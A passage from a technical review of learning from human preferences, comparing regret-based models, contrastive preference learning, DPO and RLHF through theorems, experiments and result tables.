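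When the researchers shifted the scores so that the best action in every state had exactly 0, the two approaches performed identically. They don't recommend this shift, because it could change the best policy if people had chosen by summed reward. They suggest instead including clips that continue after the episode ends, much like DAC's absorbing states. Including these clips moved the best scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

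Even when both approaches find the same policy, reinforcement learning needs more computation and experience. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot developers already avoid part of this problem, because they usually treat each complete response as a single action and maximise its score without adding up scores over later turns. This is equivalent to acting greedily on an advantage.

### Separating goals from beliefs

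Acting greedily on people's preferences assumes that they know how to reach their goals. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid but wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left comes back in on the right. This person prefers clips in which the robot moves left, and a greedy policy would copy the mistake. A method that uses the true layout to infer a reward from the advantages would produce a reward for being on the left, as if that were the person's goal.

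Their remedy is to fit a reward and a value together:

P(h over h′) = σ( Σ r̂(s_t, a_t) + V̂(s_T) − Σ r̂(s′_t, a′_t) − V̂(s′_T′) )

The mistaken belief ends up in V̂, and the agent plans with r̂ alone. This table gives their conclusions about which learning methods would recover the person's goals from unlimited data:

| How the person chooses | Fit summed rewards | Fit advantages | Fit rewards and a final value |
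|---|---|---|---|
| By summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct |
| By reward and expected value | No | No | Yes |

They tested the remedy on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips, a lot for 25 states, to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

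Showing people pairs of clips that end in the same state is more efficient, because the final values cancel. The remedy can't work if every comparison shows single steps from the same state, because the rewards cancel and only the values affect the choice. Small errors may also remain, and in the three-state example with M = 100, mistaking just over 1% of the value for reward would be enough to trap the agent at the means.

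### Learning a policy from preferences

If preferences contain information about advantages, a method can use them to train a policy without a reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) do this in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. They use the same link between policies and soft Q-functions as SQIL and IQ-Learn, with α setting how random the best policy is:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

Substituting this into the regret model gives

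P(h over h′) = σ( Σ γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t) − Σ γ^t α log π(a′_t|s′_t) )

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses this formula to train the policy directly, as a classifier of which clip the person preferred. It doesn't need a reward model, a Q-function or bootstrapping. It also avoids the unknown constant that was a problem for learned advantages, because a policy's action probabilities must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy when given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour untried actions, so CPL gives the rejected clip less weight to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

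*Contrastive Preference Learning* compares its method, CPL, with P-IQL, which learns a reward from the preferences and then runs offline reinforcement learning. CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks when the inputs were numerical states and there was one comparison for every two clips. With camera images and equally few comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about the same on most tasks. CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

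The preferences in that test were simulated with the regret model, so they satisfied CPL's main assumption. Results with 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset were mixed. The comparison used recorded data from two simulated walking and hopping robots, and included Preference Transformer, another method with a learned reward:

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
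| Walker, medium and expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on the walker's replay data because one person labelled the clips by fixed rules, which may not match the regret model. They had few preferences, so they first trained a model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer and used it to label more pairs. This version of CPL therefore had a separate model of human judgement, although that model scored whole clips rather than individual steps.

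Later work such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of CPL that compares the policy with a reference policy, replacing log π with log(π/π_ref). If each clip is one action and both clips start in the same state, this version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. The shared state is the user's prompt, the action is a complete response y, and π_ref is the model before preference training:

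P(y over y′) = σ( α log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − α log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] )

The two-stage alternative, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on the same pairs and then optimises the language model against it. When people compare complete responses and nothing follows, the value after the response is zero, so the reward model has no future value to mix into the reward. Comparing DPO with RLHF therefore tests whether a reward model helps even when the learned reward doesn't include future value.

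### The same data, but a simpler function to learn

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a policy directly on human comparisons can give exactly the same policy as learning a reward model from those comparisons and then optimizing the policy against it. This requires that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum. If training uses a reference policy, the policy model must also be able to represent the best policy. A reward model can't add information about people's preferences, because it learns everything from the same comparisons.

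In their experiments, however, the two-stage route did better. They trained language models to summarise online posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same network and training both on the same preferences. They used the DPO loss for both routes to rule out differences between optimisers. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the preferences.

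Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the two-stage version barely helped, so the extra samples alone probably don't explain it. The reward model was also better than the policy at predicting held-out preferences, even though both had trained on the same pairs. They therefore propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model learns the simpler function from the preferences, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward.

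This explanation predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested that in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a summary is hardly harder than judging it. The two-stage route improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- **Scoring by word overlap.** They replaced the preference labels with a score for how closely a summary matches a human-written one. Judging then requires knowing the human's text, which would also be enough to write the summary. The two-stage route brought no improvement.

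DPO's task is harder because its implicit reward is a Q-function when the model writes one word at a time. To choose the first word well, the policy has to account for everything that could follow. DPO has to learn this from the human comparisons, whereas LAEO learns about the future from unlabelled trajectories. RLHF uses the comparisons only to learn the reward, and the policy can learn the consequences of its word choices by generating more text, which needs no further human labels.

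Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when the models are too limited. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure a policy by its true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
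| **Policy model can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

A flawed reward model can make the two-stage route worse, as Eysenbach and colleagues argued for success examples. But if the policy is the weaker model, RLHF can still find the best policy that model can represent, while DPO may not. Collecting new comparisons during DPO training doesn't always close this gap.

With limited data, the two-stage route can do better even if both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word responses in which the reward for the first word depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that uses this sparsity has a squared error at most on the order of k log d / n. DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, because the first word's Q-value also includes what the reference model is likely to write next, which can depend on all the features.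 With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's bound is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

The practical significance of this result is less certain, because the smaller error requires a method that searches for the best set of k features, which is generally slow. For a faster method, the guaranteed error is of order √(k log d / n). But the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², and in that range the faster method's guarantee is weaker than d/n. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the faster method beats DPO.

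Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, agreed with the theory. Shi and colleagues used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward and compared RLHF with a version of DPO that collects new comparisons. RLHF did better when they gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers. DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

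Swamy and colleagues expect the two-stage route's advantage to grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns. But if people compare parts of such conversations, their choices will also depend on how they expect the rest to go, so the reward model may again learn value. Neither study tests that case.
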